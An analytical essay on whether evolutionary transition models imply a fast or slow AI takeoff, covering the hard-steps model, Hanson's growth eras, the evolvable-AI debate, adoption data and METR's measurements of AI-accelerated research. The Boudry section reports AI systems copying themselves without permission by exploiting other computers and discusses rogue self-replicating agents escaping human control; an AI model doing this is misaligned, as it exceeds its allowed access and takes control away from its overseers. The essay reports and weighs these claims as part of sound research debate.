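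The gaps are also more even than the hard-steps model would lead us to expect. With five steps, the standard deviation of each wait is about 85 percent of its average length, so waits of 200 million and two billion years in the same history would not be unusual. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, by the geobiologist Daniel Mills and colleagues, lists the five most popular candidates: life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, eukaryotes, animals and *Homo sapiens*. They are 0.84 billion years apart on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.4 billion. A few gaps can easily be this even by chance, but even spacing may also have influenced which candidates became popular, since Hanson and others had proposed it as a test of which events were hard steps.

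According to a letter in the science review Inference, Earth's history is roughly consistent with anything from two to ten hard steps, so the dates don't settle the number.

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) fixed the list of transitions and asked what the dates imply about how hard each one was. In their main four-step case, Earth becomes habitable 4.2 billion years ago and remains habitable for another billion years from now. Life appears 3.8 billion years ago, eukaryotes 1.8 billion years ago, sex 1.2 billion years ago, and intelligence today. The waits are 0.4, 2.0, 0.6 and 1.2 billion years, which do not steadily decline. Their average is 1.05 billion years, very close to the 1.04 billion that the hard-steps model predicts.

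Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assumed almost nothing about how long each transition should take. They allowed expected waits from a few minutes, roughly the fastest that bacteria can divide, to ten billion billion years, and gave each factor of ten the same prior probability. This prior gave an 18 percent probability that intelligence had a better than 1 in 100 chance of evolving within the Earth's lifetime. Taking the dates of the transitions into account reduced that probability to 0.03 percent.

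The dates are strong evidence against very short typical waits, because a transition that normally takes a million years would hardly ever take a billion. They are much weaker evidence against very long ones, because observers can exist only where every necessary step happened in time. Those observers will see waits that fit within their planet's lifetime even if the usual wait is a trillion years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that even evidence of eukaryotes three billion years ago would not rule out an expected wait of more than a trillion years.

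The estimated rarity of intelligence therefore depends heavily on which waiting times one is willing to consider at the start. In a three-step version, ruling out expected waits above 40 billion years leaves a 10 percent probability that intelligence had a better than 1 in 10 chance of evolving. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think such a limit is unreasonably low. But the more modest conclusion, that an observed interval is a poor guide to a step's difficulty, follows from the cancellation in Carter's derivation and doesn't require their extreme upper limit.

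This undermines the fast forecast separately from the problem of how the events were selected. If the major steps were hard, the intervals between them would not show how fast evolution was working, even if every date were exact and the list were beyond dispute. A shorter interval would not mean that the next step had become easier. The model also does not predict when a new transition will follow the appearance of intelligent observers. The billion or so years left over is the time until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, not the time until AI arrives.

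Hard steps can even appear to accelerate when no step speeds up the next. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, extend the hard-steps model to include disasters that can undo a transition. If disasters harm complex life more than simple life, the steps get closer together towards the present. This is probably because fragile life tends to be wiped out if its next step takes too long, so observers mostly arise in histories where the late steps came quickly. The trend would then be a selection effect, and observers could not assume it would continue.

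### The alternative that Earth was not ready

Mills and colleagues think there may have been no hard steps at all. When a transition seems to have happened only once, people usually infer that it was unlikely, but the paper gives several other possible explanations. For example, other lineages may have made the same transition and died out. *Paulinella*, the amoeba that acquired photosynthesis separately from plants, has only three known photosynthetic species. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not have recognised them as a second origin.

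The first lineage to succeed may also have stopped others from following, either by occupying the available habitats or by changing the planet. For example, photosynthesis added oxygen to the air, which removed the conditions in which life had begun. If earlier lineages did block later ones, a transition could be quite likely and still happen only once.

Mills and colleagues then explain the dates by when the Earth became suitable for each form of life. Cyanobacteria can't grow above about 73 °C, and by some disputed estimates the early ocean was hotter than 70 °C. People need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen to live somewhere permanently, a level the air reached reliably only 420 to 400 million years ago. On this account, humans could not have appeared during the first 91 percent of the Earth's history, however quickly evolution worked.

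Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had tried a version of this explanation. They assumed that the last two transitions in their model could not begin until oxygen was plentiful and vertebrates lived on land, which made the waits for those transitions much shorter. They still assigned more than 60 percent of the probability to rates so slow that intelligence had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of evolving. But they used the same very wide range of possible waiting times, and the fact that the dates can't rule out slow rates doesn't show that the rates were slow.

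Mills and colleagues don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. They call it a category error to use the list of major transitions as a list of hard steps, since many of them, such as the evolution of insect colonies, had nothing to do with human origins. A second, independent origin of life or of the complex cell would be strong evidence against that step being hard.

Their account leaves more room for one transition to prepare the next, because living things made many of the conditions that later transitions needed. But like Snooks's account, it doesn't determine how long the wait between transitions is. Once cyanobacteria were producing oxygen, it was probably bound to build up in the air eventually, but geologists still disagree about whether that took around 100,000 years or hundreds of millions.

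## Years, generations or doublings: which clock carries over to AI

Eukaryotes took about a billion years to become the ocean's main producers of food. Nobody expects AI to take that long to transform the world, so the eukaryotes' lag has to be converted to AI's timescale before it can serve as evidence. The result depends almost entirely on whether the lag is measured in years, generations or doublings.

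### Converting a billion years

| What carries over | Eukaryotes' lag | Equivalent lag for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1 billion years | 1 billion years |
| Generations, at one AI copy a second | 370 billion generations | 12,000 years |
| Generations, at one model release every six months | 370 billion generations | 180 billion years |
| Share of the preceding interval | A half to one | 15 to 30 years |

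The generation figures assume that early eukaryotes divided about once a day, which gives 3.7 × 10¹¹ generations in a billion years. At one model release every six months, that many generations would take 13 times the age of the universe.

The last row compares the lag with the interval before it. The oldest eukaryote fossils date from about 2.05 billion years after the first cells, and algae became dominant 1.1 billion years later, so the lag was about half as long as the interval. If eukaryotes began with the mitochondrion, the interval and the lag are both about 1.6 billion years. At the same ratios, the lag for AI would be 15 to 30 years, if the interval before AI is the 30 years in which stored information became digital.

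Each conversion assumes something about what caused the delay. Calendar years carry over if the evolution of eukaryotes was held up by processes that run at their own pace, such as the build-up of oxygen. AI needs power stations, chip factories and changes in the law, which also take calendar time, though far less than a billion years.

Generations carry over if the lag was mostly a wait for natural selection to find some missing trait. Even then, population size also matters, because a rare mutation turns up sooner in a larger population. If each of N cells has a chance μ of the right mutation per generation, the average wait is about 1/(Nμ) generations, so a population a thousand times larger waits a thousandth as long. An ocean of cells makes far more attempts per generation than a laboratory with a few hundred model variants. Measured by attempts, AI would be slower still, unless its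 attempts are much better than random ones.

Measuring time as a share of the preceding interval carries over to AI if whatever brings transitions closer together also makes them spread faster. The forecast of a fast takeoff needs the same assumption, so someone who expects a slow takeoff can get a believable number from this clock only by accepting much of the case for acceleration.

Farming offers a rough test of the three clocks. It began about 10,000 years ago, and Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, estimates that it became the largest part of the human economy around 4900 BC, a lag of about 3,000 years. The eukaryotes' lag was some 370,000 times longer. The mismatch is worse in generations, since the eukaryotes' lag contained over 100 million times as many cell divisions as farming's had annual harvests. The lags differ much less as shares of the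 preceding interval. Farming's lag was about 3 percent of that interval, if language is the transition before it, and digital storage's was about 6 percent, compared with 50 to 100 percent for eukaryotes.

So the third clock fits these cases best, although there are only three of them and the intervals depend on which list of transitions is used. If digitisation is the transition before AI, shares of 3 to 100 percent imply a lag of one to 30 years. If language, the last entry on Szathmáry's list, is the transition before AI, the same shares imply a lag of 3,000 to 100,000 years.

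### Measuring history in doublings

Hanson prefers another clock, the time an economy takes to double. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he divides human history into three eras of roughly steady growth.

| Era | Doubling time | Doublings during the era | Length of the changeover to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 250,000 years | 9 | |
| Farming | 900 years | 7 | A few thousand years |
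| Industry | 15 years | 10 by 2008 | A few hundred years |

Growth was about 250 times faster under farming than under hunting, and about 60 times faster under industry than under farming. Each transition took less time than one doubling in the era before it. If "a few" means three, the transition to farming took about 1 percent of a hunting-era doubling, and the transition to industry took a third of a farming-era doubling. For a 15-year doubling, the same proportions give two months and five years. With today's doubling time of about 23 years, the longer estimate becomes nearly eight years.

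These figures are closer to takeoff than to the lag, because a new sector can grow for a long time before it affects the total. Hanson notes that the number of scientific journals was already doubling every 15 years from about 1750, when the world economy took around a century to double. Suppose a new sector starts as a share s of the economy and doubles every d years, while the rest hardly grows. It catches up after about

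lag ≈ d × log₂(1/s)

A sector that starts at a millionth of the economy needs about 20 doublings to match the economy's initial size. That takes 18,000 years at farming's rate, 300 years at industry's, and 10 years if each doubling takes six months. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the computing power used to train AI models doubles every six months. But computing power is an input, and the same post notes that exponential growth in inputs becomes increasingly hard to sustain. Hanson likewise thinks that fast-growing parts of the economy almost always slow down before they speed up the whole economy.

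He expects growth to accelerate by a factor of 60 to 250 again in the next era, so that the world economy doubles every week to month. But dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. The week-to-month range fits his 1998 paper better, because that paper treats the transition to industry as unfinished and puts industry's underlying doubling time at 6.3 years. On that basis, the next era's doubling time would be 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

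The model behind this estimate combines the output of the old era, x, with that of the new one, y:

total output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

If *a* is large, the total follows whichever is bigger, so the changeover is sharp, while if *a* is close to zero, growth speeds up gradually. Hanson estimates *a* at 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and at 0.094 for industry, which helped farming and benefited from it.

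The model has predicted growth poorly since he published it. It implied that industry's contribution would overtake farming's in 2020, when growth would be the average of the two eras' rates, or about 5.7 percent a year, nearly twice the actual rate. Another model in the same paper fits the past almost as well, and its estimates for the next doubling time range from about two and a half weeks to four years. Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* draws a milder forecast from the same three eras, with a fourth era bringing double-digit annual growth. The data are too sparse to show which forecast is right, since Hanson has only two population estimates for the whole period before 10,000 BC.

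His account of why a changeover might be sharp doesn't depend on those numbers. He compares the tasks that machines do best to land under a rising sea. So far machines have taken over a few tasks at a time, which has mostly raised the value of the work people still do. But if many jobs need about the same level of ability, they form a plateau that a small further rise would flood all at once. Steady capability growth could then cause a sudden jump in output.

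The speed of the next era doesn't tell us when it will begin. According to IEEE Spectrum's article, the next era was already overdue in 2008 if the industrial era lasts for as many doublings as earlier human eras did. If it lasts for 16 doublings, as the growth of animal brains did, the next era will begin around 2075. According to a discussion on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Hanson also likes to extrapolate the share of the economy that AI has automated so far, which gives a wait of centuries.

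### Why AI may need fewer generations

Hanson expects faster growth partly because people can build machine workers much more quickly than they can raise and educate human ones. Szathmáry, the virus biologist Viktor Müller and the AI researcher Luc Steels argue that AI may need fewer generations as well as shorter ones.

Their paper on "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution, appeared in PNAS in April 2026. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives their main reasons. AI systems can improve by design instead of waiting for useful mutations, and a new model can start from everything an older one learned, whereas a child doesn't inherit its parents' piano lessons. Developers can also merge models or pass on small add-on modules, as The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new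 phase of evolution* explains. An AI system might even work out what function it lacks and find the code online, which Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) compares to bacteria copying antibiotic resistance from other lineages.

Lo and Zhao (*Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, 2026) calculate how much difference this makes. In their model, each generation meets one of two environments at random, and each environment rewards one of two actions. A lineage grows fastest if the share of its members taking each action matches the odds. Lo and Zhao count how many generations a population needs to adapt after the odds change.

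Under Darwinian evolution, behaviour is fixed at birth, so the population has to wait for a lineage that already behaves well to outgrow the others. Its average advantage per generation, in natural logarithms, is

p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

where p is the probability of the first environment and f is the proportion of the other lineages' members that take the action it rewards. If p is 0.8 and f is 0.6, the advantage is about 0.09. A well-adapted lineage that starts out a million times smaller than the rest catches up after about 150 generations, and one that starts a trillion times smaller needs about 300. The wait has no upper limit, because the right lineage can be as rare as one likes.

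If individuals can learn and pass on what they learn, a population can adapt even if nobody starts close to the best behaviour. If each generation closes a tenth of the remaining gap, the gap shrinks to a hundredth of its original size in 44 generations. Adaptation is faster still if each individual also tries several variants of itself and keeps the best, provided that learning works well enough. But each extra variant adds less. In the most favourable case the gain grows with the logarithm of the number of variants, so a hundred variants give only twice the gain of ten. On hard problems the gain approaches a ceiling.

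The eukaryotes' lag of 370 billion generations is therefore a poor guide to how many generations AI would need. But a search that takes few rounds can still be slow if each round takes a long time. A protein of 100 amino acids has 20¹⁰⁰ possible versions, and Arc Institute's *MULTI-evolve* notes that recent machine-learning methods still needed tens of thousands of measurements or 5 to 10 rounds of testing to find good ones. As the models improve, laboratory experiments become the bottleneck again, and they take as long for an AI as for a person.

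Inheritance also works less well in practice than in Lo and Zhao's equations. *Self-Evolving Software Agents* (2026) describes prototype AI agents that revise their own goals and actions but don't yet pass on behaviour reliably. Lo and Zhao also show that if the test used to pick the best variants differs from what developers want, trying more variants brings the system to the wrong behaviour sooner, while its scores keep rising. Benchmark results could then improve much faster than useful work does.

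It isn't clear whether a generation of AI means a new model or a round of attempts at a problem. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 of its agents had reached a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in about 88 hours, and had then verified it with the proof checker Lean in another 17. Lo and Zhao compare the search to evolution because the agents shared findings and built on the most promising attempts. If each round of attempts counts as a generation, the search went through many generations in under four days without a new model.

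Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, count prompts, memories, tools and code among the things AI can inherit. Some AI systems may have no generations. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that natural selection can act on things that never reproduce. If so, a system that its owner keeps updating in place could evolve without any generations to count.

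### What changes when humans control the copying

The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks Müller and colleagues exaggerate how close AI is to dangerous evolution. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he argues that people have domesticated AI, because they decide which systems get copied. He later condensed the argument into a letter to PNAS.

Müller and colleagues draw a similar distinction. Their abstract, which The Living Library reprints, contrasts "breeder" scenarios, in which humans choose what to copy, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which whatever spreads best survives. They and Boudry disagree about which one current research resembles. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, AI agents rewrite their own code, and the better versions produce new ones. Müller's group think techniques like this are getting closer to an ecosystem. Boudry replies that human-designed coding tests still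 determine which agents produce new versions.

He is right about that case, but domestication doesn't make AI evolution slow. Breeders can use inherited learning and designed variation too, and AI companies already do. In an earlier paper, whose abstract appears in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that evolution becomes less typically Darwinian as intelligent agents direct it more. This is a serious problem for applying biological clocks to AI, because the features that could make AI evolve quickly also make its evolution unlike that of eukaryotes.

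Boudry estimates the timing in generations. He thinks AI will want to survive or dominate only if someone programs it to, or after thousands of generations of blind selection. In *What Does AI Want?*, he says millions. At one model release every six months, a thousand generations would take 500 years. But if AI agents escaped and copied themselves every hour, a thousand generations would take six weeks and a million would take 114 years. At one copy a minute, a million would take less than two years. So his argument is reassuring only while people control the copying. Boudry largely accepts this, as he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents and thinks some will probably get loose eventually.

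Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, note that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and have done so without permission by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Because progress may speed up further progress, they think people should state any timescale with "restrained confidence". That applies to their own warnings as much as to Boudry's doubts. In their April paper, they also acknowledge that AI still depends on humans for its upkeep. A program might copy itself in a second, but it can't spread to more computers than people have built, at least until machines can build them.

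Boudry also considers it very implausible that a rogue AI could improve fast enough to defeat everyone before they could respond. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and people have kept computer viruses under control for decades. He mentions one exception, the large animals that early humans hunted to extinction. That exception matters because humans could invent new ways to hunt much faster than the animals could evolve defences. Boudry replies that rogue AI would face domesticated AI, which could presumably keep up. Even if he is right about rogue AI, takeoff could still be fast, because obedient AI systems could double the world economy in a year.

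### How fast humans and AI could merge

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), Rainey proposes ways a joint human–AI individual could evolve, and their speeds differ greatly depending on what reproduces. In one, Rainey imagines a law that requires everyone to carry an AI device and to have its contents copied to their children's devices. Families would then pass on genes and AI together, and natural selection could act on the combination. Each generation would take 25 years or more.

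An experiment with bacteria gives some idea of how many generations this kind of selection needs. Rainey's colleagues grew red and green strains together in 60 wells. Every 48 hours they picked 30 communities and used each to start two new ones. The faster-growing green strain had taken over every community after 35 rounds when they picked at random, but both strains survived when they picked the communities with the most even mix. The 35 rounds took 70 days, whereas 35 human generations would take nearly 900 years.

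Rainey expects people to become dependent on their devices "rapidly" under such a law, but if the change is measured in family generations, this could mean centuries. Learning could make them dependent much sooner, because an AI device and its owner can adapt to each other within a few years, long before natural selection has any noticeable effect.

*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes two other routes besides this family one. In one, AI systems reproduce and evolve by themselves and then form partnerships with people. The AI partner could go through thousands of generations in one human lifetime, much as bacterial cells divide many times between rounds of the experiment. In the other, AI doesn't reproduce at all, but changes how human evolution works by influencing how people live. Updates could improve the AI every few months, while any genetic change in humans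 would still take many generations.

A combination of humans and AI may be slow even if its AI half is fast. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) describes a future in which humans supply the reproduction and energy while AI handles the information. Such a pair could reproduce no faster than people do. But takeoff doesn't require humans and AI to merge into a new kind of individual. AI could transform the world within one human generation, and a merger might follow centuries later or never happen.

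Companies could get around the limit that human reproduction sets. Rainey points out that businesses compete but don't normally have offspring that resemble them. If AI held a company's routines, knowledge and training methods, the owners could copy them into a new company. The new AI-run company would get its people by hiring instead of through births, and it would tend to keep those who followed its routines. A generation of companies would then last only as long as it takes to set up a business.

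## When the AI transition began and how fast it is spreading

No human–AI individual of the kind Rainey describes exists yet, but Gillings and colleagues think the next transition is already under way. Measuring AI's lag requires first settling whether the transition has begun, because the measurement needs a start date as well as a measure of dominance. The proposed start dates are more than 5,000 years apart.

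### Five possible start dates

The last two columns below show how much of the lag would already be over if AI became dominant in 2030 or in 2100.

| Possible onset | What was new | Years so far | Share over, if dominant in 2030 | Share over, if dominant in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, about 3200 BC | A store of information outside the brain | 5,200 | 99.9% | 99% |
| Electronic computers, about 1950 | Programs that machines can store and copy | 76 | 95% | 51% |
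| Mass digitisation, about 1985 | A rapid shift to digital storage | 41 | 91% | 36% |
| Deep learning, 2012 | Large neural networks that beat hand-designed methods | 14 | 78% | 16% |
| Chatbots, 2022 | General-purpose AI that anyone can talk to | 4 | 50% | 5% |

If AI becomes dominant in 2030, we are near the end of an 80-year transition that began with computers, or halfway through an eight-year one that began with chatbots. The forecast is the same, whether the transition is called slow or fast. The start date changes the forecast only when a forecaster adds the lag from a past transition to it to predict when AI will become dominant.

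If onset means the first appearance of a new information system, 1950 is the strongest candidate among the four modern dates. Digital storage began to replace paper and tape in the mid-1980s, so that date marks the spread of an existing system. So does 2022, since OpenAI built its chatbot ChatGPT on a type of model it already had. 2012 is a stronger candidate than those two because a neural network stores what it has learned as a list of numbers, which anyone with the file can copy exactly. But researchers had trained small neural networks since the 1950s, and in 2012 large ones started winning competitions. In Erwin's terms, this looks more like a novelty becoming an innovation.

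The AI transition might also begin in the future. In a table of past transitions, Gillings and colleagues start the "biological-digital" one at the present and list what will emerge from it as unknown. They expect a critical point at which digital and biological information either compete or fuse into a larger organism. If a transition requires a new kind of individual, the AI transition has hardly begun, because AI still depends on people for its chips and electricity.

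By contrast, *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) divides the history of AI into five eras, starting in 1943, 1956, 1986, 2012 and 2017. The first four lasted 13, 30, 26 and 5 years, and the current one has already lasted nine, so the eras have not steadily shortened. The paper also divides the current era into four epochs, and counting the start of each as a transition would make transitions appear to speed up much more sharply. The earlier lists had the same problem with recent events.

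### How many people use AI, and for how much of their work

OpenAI announced on 29 September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, about one person in seven worldwide. Alphabet announced on 28 October that Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. The two figures can't be added, because many people use both products and a monthly user may open the app only once a month.

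Growth in users has slowed. ChatGPT went from 100 million weekly users in 2023 to over 800 million in October 2025, an eightfold rise in about two years. A year later, OpenAI's total was about one and a half times that. Growth had to slow eventually, since there are only 8.3 billion people.

Revenue growth, by contrast, has accelerated. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 he covers. But total growth can accelerate even if neither of the two main companies is growing faster than before. OpenAI has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so as Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total, the total's growth rate moves towards Anthropic's. Todd leaves open whether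 Anthropic can keep growing this fast once it is most of the market.

Suppose AI companies take in $100 billion a year, a little under 0.1 percent of world output. Their revenue would equal a tenth of today's world output in about four years at the 2024 growth rate, or in a little over two years at the 2026 rate. Hanson would expect growth to slow well before then. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of AI's importance, and Todd thinks it probably understates AI's value because competition holds prices down.

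The amount of work people hand over to AI is more relevant to takeoff. LeadDev describes a study in which Google researchers analysed 15 million anonymised interactions with Google's AI products. People in many occupations used them, but use was still "shallow and overwhelmingly collaborative in nature", and AI rarely did a whole task. The researchers also found AI's effect hard to see in the usual statistics on employment, productivity and growth. The study covers only Google's products, so it could miss heavier use elsewhere, such as by programmers who run Claude all day.

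Near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI.

AI already has many users but is far from doing most of the work. Grasses were in a similar position 50 million years ago. AI doing half of the work that people did at computers before chatbots would be a reasonable counterpart to algae producing most of the ocean's food. Nobody measures AI's share of that work directly, but Google's finding on whole tasks suggests it is still some way below half.

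### The forty-year delay in electric factories

Economists also have a slow forecast, and its lags are short enough to apply to AI without scaling down from geological time. The economic historian Paul David wrote *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) when computers were widespread but did not seem to be raising measured productivity. He looked for an explanation in the history of electric power.

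Central power stations opened in London and New York in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they didn't reach half until about 1920. Much of the delay came from the buildings. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. Many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because builders could then put up single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. But the old factories still ran, so it often made sense to wait until they wore out before replacing them.

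Productivity growth in American manufacturing rose by about five percentage points in the 1920s, and David linked roughly half of the rise to electric motors. As with the algae, a rapid change followed a long wait, but the rapid part still took a decade and fell far short of doubling the economy in four years.

A 40-year lag would have ended in 1990 if the AI transition began in 1950. It would end about now if the transition began in the mid-1980s, in 2052 if it began in 2012, and in 2062 if it began in 2022. David was comparing electricity with computers, and American productivity growth picked up for about a decade from the mid-1990s, some 45 years after the first commercial computers. The wait he described may be mostly over if AI is the latest use of computers, but most of it lies ahead if AI requires offices and hospitals to reorganise again.

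AI can reach users more easily than electricity did, because ChatGPT ran on phones and browsers people already had. Each home had to be wired for electricity, and after 17 years of central power stations only about 3 percent of American homes had electric light. This advantage helps less with reorganising work, which was the slow part in David's factories. Baciak and colleagues cite a 2025 MIT report that found no measurable return from 95 percent of companies' AI pilots. The report relied on small samples, so the exact figure is unreliable. Even if it is roughly right, it could mean either that the technology doesn't work or that companies have added it without reorganising their work around it.

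### The case for AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known argument of this kind about AI in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They separate progress in AI methods from building useful products, and both from adoption. Adoption moves only as fast as people, organisations and laws change. It is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, and better models don't remove that limit.

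Narayanan and Kapoor were sceptical of adoption figures. In an August 2024 survey, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, less than two years after it came on the market, but the responses implied that AI assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. They also noted that trying a chatbot costs nothing, whereas early users of personal computers had to buy one.

In a follow-up that September, they added a supporting example from OpenAI's figures. Nearly a year after the company released its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of free ChatGPT users used such a model on a given day. But what happened next supports their argument less well. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began choosing the model for its users, and the share rose to 7 percent within days, so some delays in adoption last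 only until a company changes a default setting.

Scott Alexander and other members of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the fast-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, replied with *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They argued that doctors, lawyers and programmers had started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to approve. In *AI 2027*, the early acceleration happens inside an AI company. A company can use its own models for research as soon as they are ready, however slowly hospitals and courts adopt them.

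Later in 2025, people from both sides published a list of points they agreed on, including that AI will remain a normal technology until it can do more or less everything that people can, and that an AI like that would not be normal if it arrived and went into use soon. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence about adoption comes from tools that people have to fit into their work. The AI Futures Project expects that AI systems will soon be able to do the fitting themselves. So the remaining disagreement is largely about how fast AI's capabilities will grow, which adoption figures don't measure.

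### How fast the best systems are improving

One widely used measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times how long people take to do various tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time, called its "time horizon". *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the time horizon in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. If that continues for a year, the horizon will be about ten times as long.

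This growth is very fast but not clearly accelerating. The doubling time fell from about seven months to about four in 2024, and the further drop from four to 3.6 is small. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, so a difference of 0.4 months could be little more than noise. The horizons themselves are less certain, because plausible errors in the human times could make them 2.3 times longer or shorter.

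The models did much worse on the parts of METR's update that needed judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It works much less well for choosing a research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was right.

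Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests for acceleration more directly. For each of four measures of capability, Epoch fitted eight types of curve, including a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola, to the early data and then checked how well each curve predicted the later data. This is a harder test than the one Panov's and Korotayev's curves passed, because those curves were fitted to all the dates at once.

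Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Overall, a pair of straight lines fit those three best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, with the second line two to three times as steep. The pair fit better than the hyperbola, but several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the shape remains uncertain. A single step up in speed is weaker support for the fast forecast than a curve that keeps getting steeper. Those three measures also rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Progress hadn't sped up on the fourth, which gave models only five attempts at each task and no outside tools.

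Epoch published that in April. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on Epoch's combined index, scoring above the earlier trend for reasoning models. A further acceleration would look like this at first, but one model above the trend isn't enough to establish a new one.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The best evidence that Yudkowsky's feedback loop has started comes from inside Anthropic, where METR staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October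 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

The estimate is fragile, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks and falling to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Outsiders also can't check it properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that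 the pace hasn't changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration becomes clear once unreleased models are counted, so a takeoff may be hard to spot from public data.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubled pace would require. Capability grows through more computing power and through better software, and AI researchers speed up only the second. If software supplied a share s of the earlier growth and now improves m times as fast, the new pace relative to the old one is

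(1 − s) + s × m

For this to equal 2, m must be 1 + 1/s, which is 3 if software supplied half of the growth and 2.5 if it supplied two-thirds. This matches the range Cotra uses. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour, so a 2.5- to 3-fold speed-up needs about 6 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra allows for a wider range of 4 to 9 times, then raises her estimate to about 10 times because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

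Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI speeds them up about 12-fold, which fits surprisingly well. But people judge such speed-ups poorly. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers typically estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. Anthropic also reports that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that this implies researchers get more than twice as much done, provided that the new code is as good as the old and no more verbose. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

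By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI had automated some parts of the work. Decrypt reported that month that Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Yet The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described self-improvement as a major factor in its recent gains in an interview published on 29 November.

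Both statements could be true, although they sound contradictory. If ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory needs ever more research effort to keep the same pace. AI could supply most of the extra effort, and so account for much of the progress, without the pace increasing. Things may also have changed between the two statements, or the executive's interview remarks may have been less carefully worded than the safety report.

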